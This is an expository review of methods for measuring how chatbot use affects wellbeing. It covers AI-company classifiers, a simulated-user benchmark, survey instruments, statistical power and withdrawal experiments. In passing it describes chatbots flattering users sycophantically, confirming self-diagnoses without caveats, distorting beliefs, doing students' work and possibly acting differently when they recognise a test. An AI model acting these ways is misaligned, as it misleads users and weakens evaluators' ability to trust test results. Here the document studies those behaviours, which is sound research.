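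Researchers can separate the two patterns by subtracting each person's own average from both the sensor score and the questionnaire score, then correlating what remains. A score that correlates only between people could help find those who are struggling, but it couldn't show whether last week's update made them worse, which is what a product team needs to know.

The amount of phone use is an unpromising feature in either case, because Winbush and colleagues found only weak links between logged use and wellbeing. Sleep and movement are more directly relevant to health, but each needs to be tested separately.

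### OpenAI's classifiers for emotional conversations

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, arranged their 25 classifiers in two layers. Five broad classifiers test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 are narrower, and each runs only if a related broad classifier returns a positive result. Twelve of these cover the user's messages, six the chatbot's, and two an exchange between them. This saves computation because most conversations contain little emotion, but anything the broad classifiers miss never reaches the narrow ones. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise readings of individual conversations.

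They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, concentrating on heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the model aloud. Among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few people in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group.

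The researchers also compared the classifiers with survey answers from about 400 users. People who agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" had more conversations that the classifiers flagged for affection, for seeking support and for the broad themes such as loneliness. This is evidence that the classifiers detect how people relate to ChatGPT. But the survey mainly asked how people saw the product, and someone who considers ChatGPT a friend can also have many other friends, so the comparison is not yet evidence about wellbeing.

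A randomised trial that OpenAI ran with MIT allowed a closer check on the classifiers, because participants also completed questionnaires about themselves. Those who were lonelier at the start, or had less contact with family and friends, triggered the classifiers more often. Two of the five broad classifiers are named after emotional dependence and problematic use, but the researchers saw no similar pattern for people who began with higher scores for those problems, so a classifier's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

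Comparing scores between groups can also mislead. In an early sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. People who want such conversations probably choose voice, so a company relying on the first comparison might have blamed the voice feature for a difference between its users.

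Phang and colleagues also tracked how often heavy users triggered each classifier from day to day. The rate was flat or falling for most of them but rose for a small group. Without repeated questionnaires from the same users, nobody can tell whether that group was getting lonelier or just more comfortable talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI accepts in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) that the classifiers are imperfect and may miss important nuances.

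### Anthropic's disempowerment classifier

The classifier that Sharma and colleagues built for Claude has a more detailed rubric, with four levels from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears they have a rare disease because of general symptoms. If Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the potential to distort the user's beliefs is rated "none". If Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, it is rated "severe".

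A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removes conversations where distortion is unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the rest for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also rates four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200.

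Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels and found that more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a program that always answered "mild" would also score above 95% if fewer than 5% of the test conversations were severe. The standard also treats "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, although several of the main results count only conversations rated moderate or severe. The screening model missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of any kind.

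The researchers found some of the classifier's mistakes themselves. When they looked for people who treat Claude as a master, it also flagged people who wanted Claude to call *them* master. They regard the results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

Conversations that scored higher on vulnerability or attachment also tended to score higher on potential distortion, which Sharma and colleagues take as support for using vulnerability and attachment as warning signs. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, which can create shared method bias even without a questionnaire. If the model rates emotional conversations as worse in every respect, the two scores will rise together even if vulnerable users are at no greater risk.

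The study came closest to measuring outcomes by searching for signs that harm had already happened. The classifier found people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and people who seemed to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures exclude any harm that users never mentioned to Claude. They also come from the transcripts, so they are not an independent check on the other scores. Anthropic proposes user interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomised trials as future work.

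### Rare problems and false alarms

Severe cases are rare, which makes even an accurate classifier unreliable about any one of them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful. A classifier has 95% sensitivity, which here means that it flags 95% of harmful conversations, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

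| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged conversations (about 9%) are harmful. If the company wrote to everyone whose conversation was flagged, about 10 in 11 messages would go to people whose conversations were not harmful.

Totals and trends suffer too. The classifier suggests that 1.09% of conversations are harmful, eleven times the true rate. If harmful conversations became twice as common, the share flagged would rise only to 1.19%, and a team watching a chart could easily miss the change. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

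true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true figure. But if the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the result is about 0.2%, twice that.

Anthropic's classifier must have far fewer false alarms than the one in the example, because it rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, and false alarms cannot exceed that share. Even so, if the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, about two thirds of the severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. At that error rate, only about 26,000 of those would be real. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, raters would have to check about 6,000 harmless conversations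 and find no false alarms.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

A company can also score a chatbot before anyone uses it. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) combined 26 benchmarks into 809 tests of whether a model's behaviour is likely to help or harm people. The tests cover areas including learning, agency, emotional dependence, health advice and privacy. In each test, a language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation of up to six turns. It is given a goal and encouraged to keep pressing if the chatbot deflects. Another language model then judges whether the tested behaviour occurred.

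Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for benefits and avoided the undesired behaviour in 53.1% of tests for harms. They did worst on learning, where they often did a student's work instead of helping the student do it. These are stress tests, so the failure rates don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. For example, chatbots avoided pet names in only 13.3% of the conversations designed to elicit them, but that doesn't mean most users encounter them.

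Where several experts had rated the same conversations, the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small, with only four tests of nine conversations each. On those tests, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had properly supported a user's learning, so the judge had little expert consensus to match on that test.

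All ten models failed every test of whether they avoid intruding on a user's planning, and the researchers want to audit the rubric and judgments before attributing the failures to the models. GPT-5.6 Luna, which acted as the judge, was also one of the ten models and came second overall. That ranking may be accurate, but a judge from a different developer would be a useful check. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

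ImpactBench has not been checked against outcomes in people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that passing a test of support for agency does not show that users become more autonomous. Validation is often weak in this field, and they cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which only 16% included any statistical testing. A six-turn simulation also cannot capture slow changes. Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session tests miss regret, hardened beliefs and growing reliance, which build up through many small nudges.

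### Where these scores belong in the order

None of these scores is trustworthy enough to rank above item surveys. The case for ranking just above raw logs is strongest for the OpenAI classifiers, because some of them agree with people's own answers. They are linked to loneliness, so they can help researchers decide whom to study, but they can't replace a questionnaire because they don't match people's answers on dependence. The disempowerment classifier has been compared only with human readers, so its results are better evidence about conversations than about users. ImpactBench has no users to measure, so it is best used to find behaviour worth testing on people.

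To rank just below a wellbeing scale, a score would have to predict people's answers on that scale in a new sample and track changes in each person's answers over time. It would also have to respond when experiments change wellbeing, and keep doing so after a company starts training on it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) finds relatively little research that estimates the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health, but it describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic versions ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions. There is therefore better evidence for using a sycophancy score than a score for pet names, although researchers would still have to show that a particular classifier detects the kind of sycophancy that did the harm.

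Companies could run some of the missing checks cheaply by asking consenting users to complete a wellbeing scale twice, a few months apart, and comparing the change in each person's answers with the change in their computed score. A study of about 800 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

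## Questionnaires about a person's wellbeing

Researchers check computed scores against questionnaires because people have evidence about their own feelings that nobody else has. A woman who sends a chatbot cheerful messages knows whether she felt cheerful when she wrote them, and she knows how much her career matters to her compared with her friendships. Lucas (2018) argues in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that people weigh such things differently, so an evaluation of a whole life has to come partly from the person living it. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of the latest guidelines for national statistics offices, therefore rules out asking one member of a household about another's wellbeing.

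This advantage applies to feelings and judgements about life, not to facts such as hours of phone use. People can also be wrong about their own wellbeing. Lucas notes that they may misremember, give weight to something irrelevant, struggle to turn a feeling into a number, or prefer not to answer honestly.

### The main instruments

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (a sense that one's life is worthwhile). The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives exact wording for questions on each. If a survey has room for only one question, the OECD recommends the life satisfaction question in the first row of this table.

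| Instrument | Sample item | Period covered | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD life satisfaction question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | These days | One answer from 0 to 10; 4 or less counts as low |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | None stated | Five statements, 1 to 7 each; total 5 to 35 |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Past two weeks | Five statements, 0 to 5 each; total times 4, giving 0 to 100; below 50 counts as low |
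| UCLA Loneliness Scale | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | None stated | 20 questions, 1 to 4 each; total 20 to 80, with higher scores lonelier |
| Experience sampling | How happy do you feel right now? | The present moment | Average over many prompts |
| Day reconstruction method | How pleasant was this part of the day? | Yesterday | Average weighted by time |

A small change in one answer can move a person across a cut-off. Suppose someone answers three WHO-5 statements with "more than half the time" (3 points) and two with "less than half the time" (2 points). The total is 13, which gives a score of 52. If one answer were a point lower, the score would be 48, which is below the threshold for low wellbeing. The OECD therefore advises reporting the average as well as the share of people below the threshold.

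In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. This avoids most problems of memory, but it is expensive and tiring. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues designed the day reconstruction method in 2004 as a cheaper alternative. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or walking the dog, and rate their feelings in each. If someone rates eight hours of work at +1, two hours of scrolling at −1 and four hours with friends at +3, the day's average is:

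(8 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 4 × 3) ÷ 14 ≈ 1.3

The questionnaire scores scrolling separately from other activities, which is useful to anyone studying an app. But researchers can't tell from this score how the person would have felt if they had spent that time without the phone.

The previous edition of the OECD's core wellbeing questions covered how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The 2025 edition moves these questions to an optional module, which the OECD considers unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. The core now consists of questions about life satisfaction, whether people find the things they do worthwhile, and their average pain over the past seven days. If a company asked 300 users how they felt yesterday, the result would depend heavily on what had happened to them that day.

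A questionnaire's title can be a poor guide to its content. Lucas points out that the Oxford Happiness Scale includes the statement "I think I look extremely attractive", and that the widely used Positive and Negative Affect Schedule has no item on whether people are happy or sad.

### How stable the answers are

To test reliability, Krueger and Schkade (2008) interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and Ed Diener and colleagues retested students when they introduced the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. The table shows their results alongside later ones that Lucas reports.

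| Measure | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One question about life satisfaction | One hour | 0.62 |
| One question about life satisfaction | Two weeks | 0.59 |
| Day reconstruction, one day each time | Two weeks | 0.64 |
| Day reconstruction, one day each time | Four weeks | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Two months | 0.82 |

Hardly anyone's life changes within an hour, so random error is the main reason that answers given an hour apart correlate at only 0.62. The correlation after two weeks is almost the same, which suggests that real change over a fortnight lowers it little. Analyses that use many years of answers to separate random error from real change put the reliability of a single question somewhat higher, at about 0.67 to 0.75.

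A scale with several questions is more reliable than a single question because random errors partly cancel. If each of five equally good questions has a reliability of 0.6, their average has a reliability of (5 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.88. A single question can still be good enough. In three large samples, Cheung and Lucas found that one life satisfaction question correlated with other variables about as strongly as longer scales did.

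### Whether the answers predict anything else

People's ratings of their own satisfaction predict what they do next, even though critics, many of them economists, object that "7 out of 10" is a made-up number because feelings have no unit. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested this with about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. The less satisfied people said they were with their home, partner, job or health, the more likely they were to have moved, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by a later survey.

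A single satisfaction score also predicted the outcome better than a set of socioeconomic variables, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children, in 9 of 12 comparisons. The margins were mostly small. For moving house in Germany, the satisfaction model explained 9.1% of the variation and the socioeconomic model 8.9%. The satisfaction model's largest lead was for job changes in Britain (4.4% against 2.0%), and the socioeconomic model's was for moving house in Australia (22.0% against 19.5%). Both models also accounted for lasting differences between individuals, so these percentages overstate how much the score or the socioeconomic variables explained alone.

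This is good evidence that people do not choose their numbers arbitrarily. Leaving a job or a partner is also a better check on a questionnaire than a click, because it is hard to do and usually deliberate. But these ratings covered particular parts of life, so they support ratings of feelings in general more than any one wellbeing scale. For life as a whole, Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes a study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years, and another that linked life satisfaction in adolescence to higher income later.

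People's reports of their own wellbeing agree moderately with reports by people who know them. The average correlation was 0.42 in a meta-analysis that Lucas cites. Some of the disagreement must arise because friends and relatives cannot see everything.

### Errors, and which of them an experiment removes

A randomised experiment removes errors that affect both groups equally but not errors that the product change causes, so the two kinds need separate treatment.

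**Mood.** In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people rated their lives much higher after writing about happy events than after writing about sad ones. Early experiments of this kind found effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations (SD), but averaged 11 people per condition. Those effects were as large as the typical effect of such exercises on mood itself, which is implausible if mood is only one influence on how people rate their lives. Nine replications, with samples five to ten times as large, put the effect at about 0.15 SD. Among almost a million Americans, the day's weather made no systematic difference to these ratings.

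Randomly assigned groups should contain similar mixes of good and bad moods, so this error usually cancels out. It may not if a company asks about life satisfaction right after a session, because an entertaining feed could raise the score by lifting people's mood for ten minutes. Even a fraction of 0.15 SD would be large compared with the usual effects of product changes. Asking at a time unrelated to use avoids the problem.

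**Question order and survey method.** A meta-analysis found that question order mostly has small effects. The main exception comes from Gallup's American surveys, where asking about politics first moderately lowered reported life satisfaction. A single question that turned attention back to the person's own life removed the effect. The OECD advises placing wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and not after questions about income or politics. It also reports that people give higher answers by phone than in person, and lower answers on the web than by either method, though the web differences may be small. These effects cancel out if the groups being compared get the same questionnaire in the same way, but not if a company compares this year's web survey with last year's phone survey.

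People recall how they felt this morning from the events themselves, but they tend to reconstruct a distant month from beliefs about how they usually feel. No single figure describes the size of this error. When a study compares people who keep using an app with people who give it up, ordinary forgetting should be similar in both groups, but beliefs about the app may differ. Someone who gave up the app for a month expecting to feel better may remember the month as better than it was.

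Momentary reports have not proved more valid overall, although they should solve this problem. In large studies, general questions about life correlated with informants' reports and other relevant measures at least as strongly as day reconstruction did. Lucas suggests several possible reasons: the two methods may measure different things, averaging dozens of answers may amplify a person's habits in using the scale, and repeated questions may lead people to exaggerate how much they vary from one situation to the next. Experience sampling is therefore the better choice for measuring short-term changes in feeling, but it has no clear advantage for measuring a person's usual level of wellbeing.

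**Social desirability.** Some people claim to be happier than they are because unhappiness is embarrassing. How much they exaggerate depends on who is asking and how private the answer is. In a comparison between two groups, the error cancels if both exaggerate equally. But if a chatbot asks the question itself, users of a friendlier version might exaggerate more to please it.

Some people answer wellbeing questionnaires using only a few prominent numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that this habit has a large effect on life satisfaction data and is linked to education and, less strongly, to income. As a result, researchers have underestimated how much education and income contribute to life satisfaction. In an experiment, random assignment should put similar numbers of these people in each group, but they still make the results less precise, because after a small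 improvement most will report no change and a few will jump by five points. Other people give the same answer to every item. The OECD recommends screening for them, which is easiest when a questionnaire mixes positive and negative items.

**Adaptation.** People get used to good and bad circumstances. If their feelings return to the old level, their ratings should too. But ratings can also be misleading because people's standards shift. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a forum post, gives the example of someone who now rates life at 7 and says that an earlier 7 was really a 5. The two original scores show no change, although the person thinks life has improved. Random assignment does not remove this error when the product itself shifts users' standards. For example, a feed full of other people's holidays might lower users' ratings without making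 their lives any worse. The post suggests asking people to re-rate their past from their present point of view, and the OECD has a question about satisfaction one year ago that could serve this purpose. Memory also affects those answers, so they can help detect a shift in standards but can't reliably correct for it.

People use rating scales differently. One person's answers may run from 6 to 8 and another's from 1 to 10. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured these habits with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. For example, if people rate the darkness of the same grey square differently, the difference is taken to reflect how they use the scale. Among about 3,350 online workers, scale use differed substantially, and the differences were related to demographic characteristics.

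Comparing randomly assigned groups cancels out some people's habit of answering one point too high, but it does not fully cancel out differences in how widely people spread their answers. Suppose a redesign helps half of users and harms the other half by the same true amount. The users it helps spread their answers narrowly and report a gain of 0.5 points, while those it harms spread theirs widely and report a loss of 1.5 points. The average reported score falls by half a point, although the true gains and losses were equal.

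People also interpret the questions differently. For example, some think about this month and others about their whole life. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) found that respondents' interpretations differ from what researchers assume and vary between social groups, but that small changes in wording bring them closer to the intended meaning.

Non-response biases survey results most when the product affects who replies. Suppose average life satisfaction is 7 and a new feature pushes 4% of users down to 3. The true average falls to 6.84, but if those users stop opening the app and never see the survey, the measured average stays at 7. The main protection is surveying people outside the app, including those who have left. A difference in reply rates between users with and without the feature is a useful warning sign, but equal rates do not prove that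 the same kinds of people replied.

### Can scores be compared across people?

One reason for scepticism about wellbeing scores, according to the Oxford working paper *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), is that a 6 out of 10 may not mean the same for two people, or for one person a year apart. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two conditions for taking scores at face value. Each one-point step must represent an equal change in feeling, and each number must mean the same for everyone at all times.

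The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged the first condition in 2019. Suppose everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answer 3 and half answer 8. Group A has the higher average, 6 compared with 5.5. But the answers show only that 8 is better than 6, not how much better. If people who answer 8 actually feel twice as good as those who answer 6, an 8 should count as 12, and group B then has the higher average, 7.5. The ranking could not reverse if everyone in group B had answered below 6. Many comparisons of averages are more like the first example, because some people in each group give higher answers than some in the other.

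Defenders reply that such extreme stretching is possible but unlikely. Kaiser and Oswald found that as satisfaction rises, the chance of leaving a home, job or partner falls in nearly a straight line. If the step from 7 to 8 were a far larger change in feeling than the step from 4 to 5, one might expect a far larger change in behaviour too. The finding supports equal steps but doesn't prove them, because nobody knows whether behaviour responds to feelings in a straight line. An uneven scale and an uneven response could offset each other and produce the same result.

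In an annex to its guidelines, the OECD (2025) reviews the critique and the replies and concludes that the data are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policy. The evidence justifies that conclusion. It is harder to show that one person's 6 equals another's, and the calibration results give good reason to doubt it. Still, Benjamin and colleagues want to correct the scores rather than discard them, and even the forum post that objects to shifting standards calls subjective wellbeing the "least wrong" metric.

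The dispute matters most to a product team when the team must weigh one user's gain against another's loss, and less when nearly everyone in an experiment moves in the same direction. If a change makes almost every user slightly more satisfied, stretching the scale can alter the size of the average gain but not its sign.

### Why product experiments seldom move a wellbeing scale

The main weakness of wellbeing scales in product decisions is low sensitivity. Life satisfaction depends on health, work, money and family, and a change to a feed is a small influence among them. The number of answers needed follows from a short calculation. With n answers in each of two groups, and scores measured in SDs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n). That is how much the difference typically varies by chance. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the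 usual 5% level, the true effect d must be about 2.8 standard errors:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16/d²

The table applies this rule, assuming an SD of 2 points on a 0–10 scale and a reply rate of 5%.

| Effect (d) | Change in average score | Answers needed per group | Users to invite per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 0.4 points | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.1 points | 6,400 | 128,000 |
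| 0.01 SD | 0.02 points | 160,000 | 3,200,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The OECD considers 5,000 people a good size for a national survey, and a survey of that size, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect an effect of 0.08 SD or more. Random error in the questionnaire increases the number of answers needed. If a change shifts people's true satisfaction by 0.05 SD and a single question has a reliability of 0.67, that number rises from 6,400 per group to about 9,600 (6,400 ÷ 0.67).

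Changes to ranking usually fall in the lower rows of the table, since platform staff estimate that these changes shift broad measures by less than 0.05 SD. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference in general wellbeing between users of a major new ranking system and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect a difference of 0.018 SD, so the average effect was probably close to that or smaller. Instagram's test of hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on wellbeing. As van der Maden and colleagues observe, wellbeing also changes slowly, while AI systems go through rapid cycles of optimisation, so a team may have altered the product again before any effect could show up on a wellbeing scale.

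An effect too small to detect can still matter. On a platform with 100 million users, the average score would fall by 0.02 points if one user in fifty, or two million people, dropped by a full point.

The harm may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose a change lowers wellbeing by 0.3 SD among the most vulnerable 5% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. The average across all users falls by 0.015 SD, which takes about 71,000 answers per group to detect. Detecting the drop among the vulnerable users alone takes about 180 answers per group. The team has to decide who counts as vulnerable before it sees the results, because a search through dozens of subgroups will usually turn up some difference by chance.

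Questions about something closer to the product are also more sensitive, because they leave out most of a person's life. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found general wellbeing much harder to raise. Meta has regularly asked users whether they encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days, and a change in ranking can shift the answers. Such questions suit a team that already knows which harm it is looking for, but they would miss harms that nobody had thought to ask about, such as lost sleep or friendships.

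## Following people over time and withdrawing the product at random

Asking the same people twice makes a wellbeing scale more sensitive. Much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, and each person's earlier answer accounts for a good part of it. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, and researchers adjust for the earlier set, an experiment needs about this many people in each group:

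n ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD with a single round of questions requires 1,600 people per group. Repeating the questions reduces that to about 580 if the correlation between rounds is 0.8, but only to about 1,340 if it is 0.4, so repetition helps most when people's answers are stable.

### What a panel study can establish

In a panel study, researchers measure the same people two or more times without assigning them to anything. A shy person may use a chatbot a lot and feel lonely in every round. Comparing that person's high-use months with their low-use months removes the influence of shyness, because it was present in both. The order of events also helps, because loneliness in July cannot have caused chatbot use in March.

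Neither comparison rules out a third factor that changes over time. Suppose a man loses his job in February. He starts talking to a chatbot right away because he has more free time, and by June he is lonely because he has lost touch with his colleagues. In the data, his chatbot use rises before his loneliness does, although losing the job caused both.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study had four rounds of questions, four months apart, and that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four. In each round, 26% to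 30% had used chatbots socially.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the following round. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection also used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, because it appears on both measures rather than on a single question. Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable trait, so any effect on it would be subtle. The difference could also be due to chance, because the analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution for that reason.

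The researchers also asked about major life events, partly to check whether something else explained the link between chatbot use and loss of social connection. Break-ups tended to precede a loss of connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link. No questionnaire can cover every life event, though.

Even comparing a person with themselves over time can fail in practice. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a short panel study with three rounds. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second round were less lonely in the third, but feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a model that separates each student's usual level from changes around it, but the calculation did not converge. The links may therefore partly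 reflect lasting differences between students, which repeated measurement was supposed to rule out.

The Character.AI study, *Living with AI Companions*, has a longer interval but only two rounds. It surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people whose use was 1 SD more intensive had wellbeing 0.08 SD lower, after adjusting for their earlier wellbeing and other characteristics. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for part of the difference. Intensity of use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later after adjusting for later use.

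The main link is thus between two sets of answers given at the same time, so it doesn't show whether chatbot use or lower wellbeing came first. Someone whose mood had sunk might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot. To test how much the timing mattered, the researchers simulated chatbot use between the rounds by mixing the earlier and later answers. The link with lower wellbeing remained, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answers.

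Drop-out is another problem, because nearly 60% of the original sample had left the recruitment platform by the follow-up. Other things being equal, people were more likely to return if they had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first round to 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only those who returned. Some of the apparent decline must therefore come from this difference in who was surveyed. The researchers adjusted their main results for the differences between returners and non-returners that the first survey had captured.

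### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment helps rule out third factors, even ones nobody has thought of, because events such as job losses and break-ups should be about equally common in both groups. The treatment effect is the change in the group that gives up the product minus the change in the group that keeps it. If loneliness falls by three points among people who give it up and by two points among those who keep it, giving it up accounts for only one point. Without a comparison group, researchers running a panel might attribute all three points to giving up the product.

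Zhao and colleagues used this design in their withdrawal experiment from May to July 2026. The two-week group had 306 American ChatGPT users and the one-day group had 319, all of whom used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. Participants completed short daily questionnaires and five surveys by the end of the experiment, and 442 answered another survey two weeks later.

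| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, during the experiment | Effect two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | −0.16 SD |
| Emotional state | Not significant | Not significant (0.08 SD) |
| Feeling competent | Not significant | 0.18 SD |
| Feeling autonomous | Not significant | 0.18 SD |
| Social support | 0.10 SD | – |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 SD | – |

The effect on loneliness is small. It would be one point on a scale with an SD of 10 points, and the margin of error runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The estimate two weeks later is larger, but its margin of error, about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, overlaps the first so much that the increase is not evidence of a growing benefit. Zhao and colleagues also planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. When a study finds a significant effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, the estimate is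 more likely to be too large than too small, although the repeated surveys made this one more precise.

Participants' reports suggest how the effect might arise. In the daily questionnaires, people on the longer break reported more social interactions, and the gap between the groups widened as the experiment went on. Time spent working did not change measurably. When asked to describe their social lives, 41.5% said they had improved and 42.3% said they had changed little or not at all. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot. AI may therefore replace conversations with people even when users don't turn to it for company.

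Emotional state did not measurably change, but it may have improved as much as loneliness did. At the follow-up, the margin of error ran from a deterioration of about 0.07 SD to an improvement of about 0.22 SD.

The gains in competence and autonomy are harder to interpret because they appeared only after people could use AI again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some psychological effects take longer to develop. People might also have felt more capable when they looked back on two weeks of managing without AI. The researchers would have missed both gains if they had stopped measuring when the break ended. But a result that appears at only one time point needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

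The break reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, as measured by the age of their account. The minutes people said they spent with AI each day did not predict the size of the reduction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. A company that used daily minutes to find affected users would have picked the wrong people. But people estimated their minutes from memory, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. Account age was also not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

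After two weeks without AI, people reported using it less than the other group did, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference between the groups was not significant. People might have exaggerated a change they felt they ought to have made, or they might have cut down on other AI services, which the ChatGPT records do not cover. The estimate from the records was also too imprecise to show whether use had returned to normal. If it had, something other than lower AI use, such as renewed contact with friends, would have to explain the lasting fall in loneliness.

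### Drop-out, payment and expectations

People can leave one group of an experiment for different reasons than they leave the other. In the two-week group, 14% did not complete the survey at the end of the break, compared with 26% in the one-day group. A likely reason is the bonus for keeping to the rules, which was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

Suppose people left the one-day group because their social lives had picked up and they had better things to do than answer surveys. If their loneliness had fallen by 0.4 SD more than that of the people who stayed, losing them would make the group look lonelier than it was by:

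0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10 SD

That is as large as the whole estimated effect. If the people who left differed from those who stayed by the same amount in both groups, most of the error would cancel, and only a difference of more than 0.8 SD would produce the same false result. Zhao and colleagues allowed for missing answers in their models and obtained similar estimates when they reweighted the data. These corrections can account for people who were less lonely at the start, but not for changes in people's lives that the surveys missed.

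Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% avoided AI throughout. The researchers analyzed all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who lapsed. Lapses aren't random, so excluding those people would undo the benefit of random assignment. Including them probably understates the effect of a complete break. If any lapse cancelled the benefit, that effect would be about 0.10 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.12 SD.

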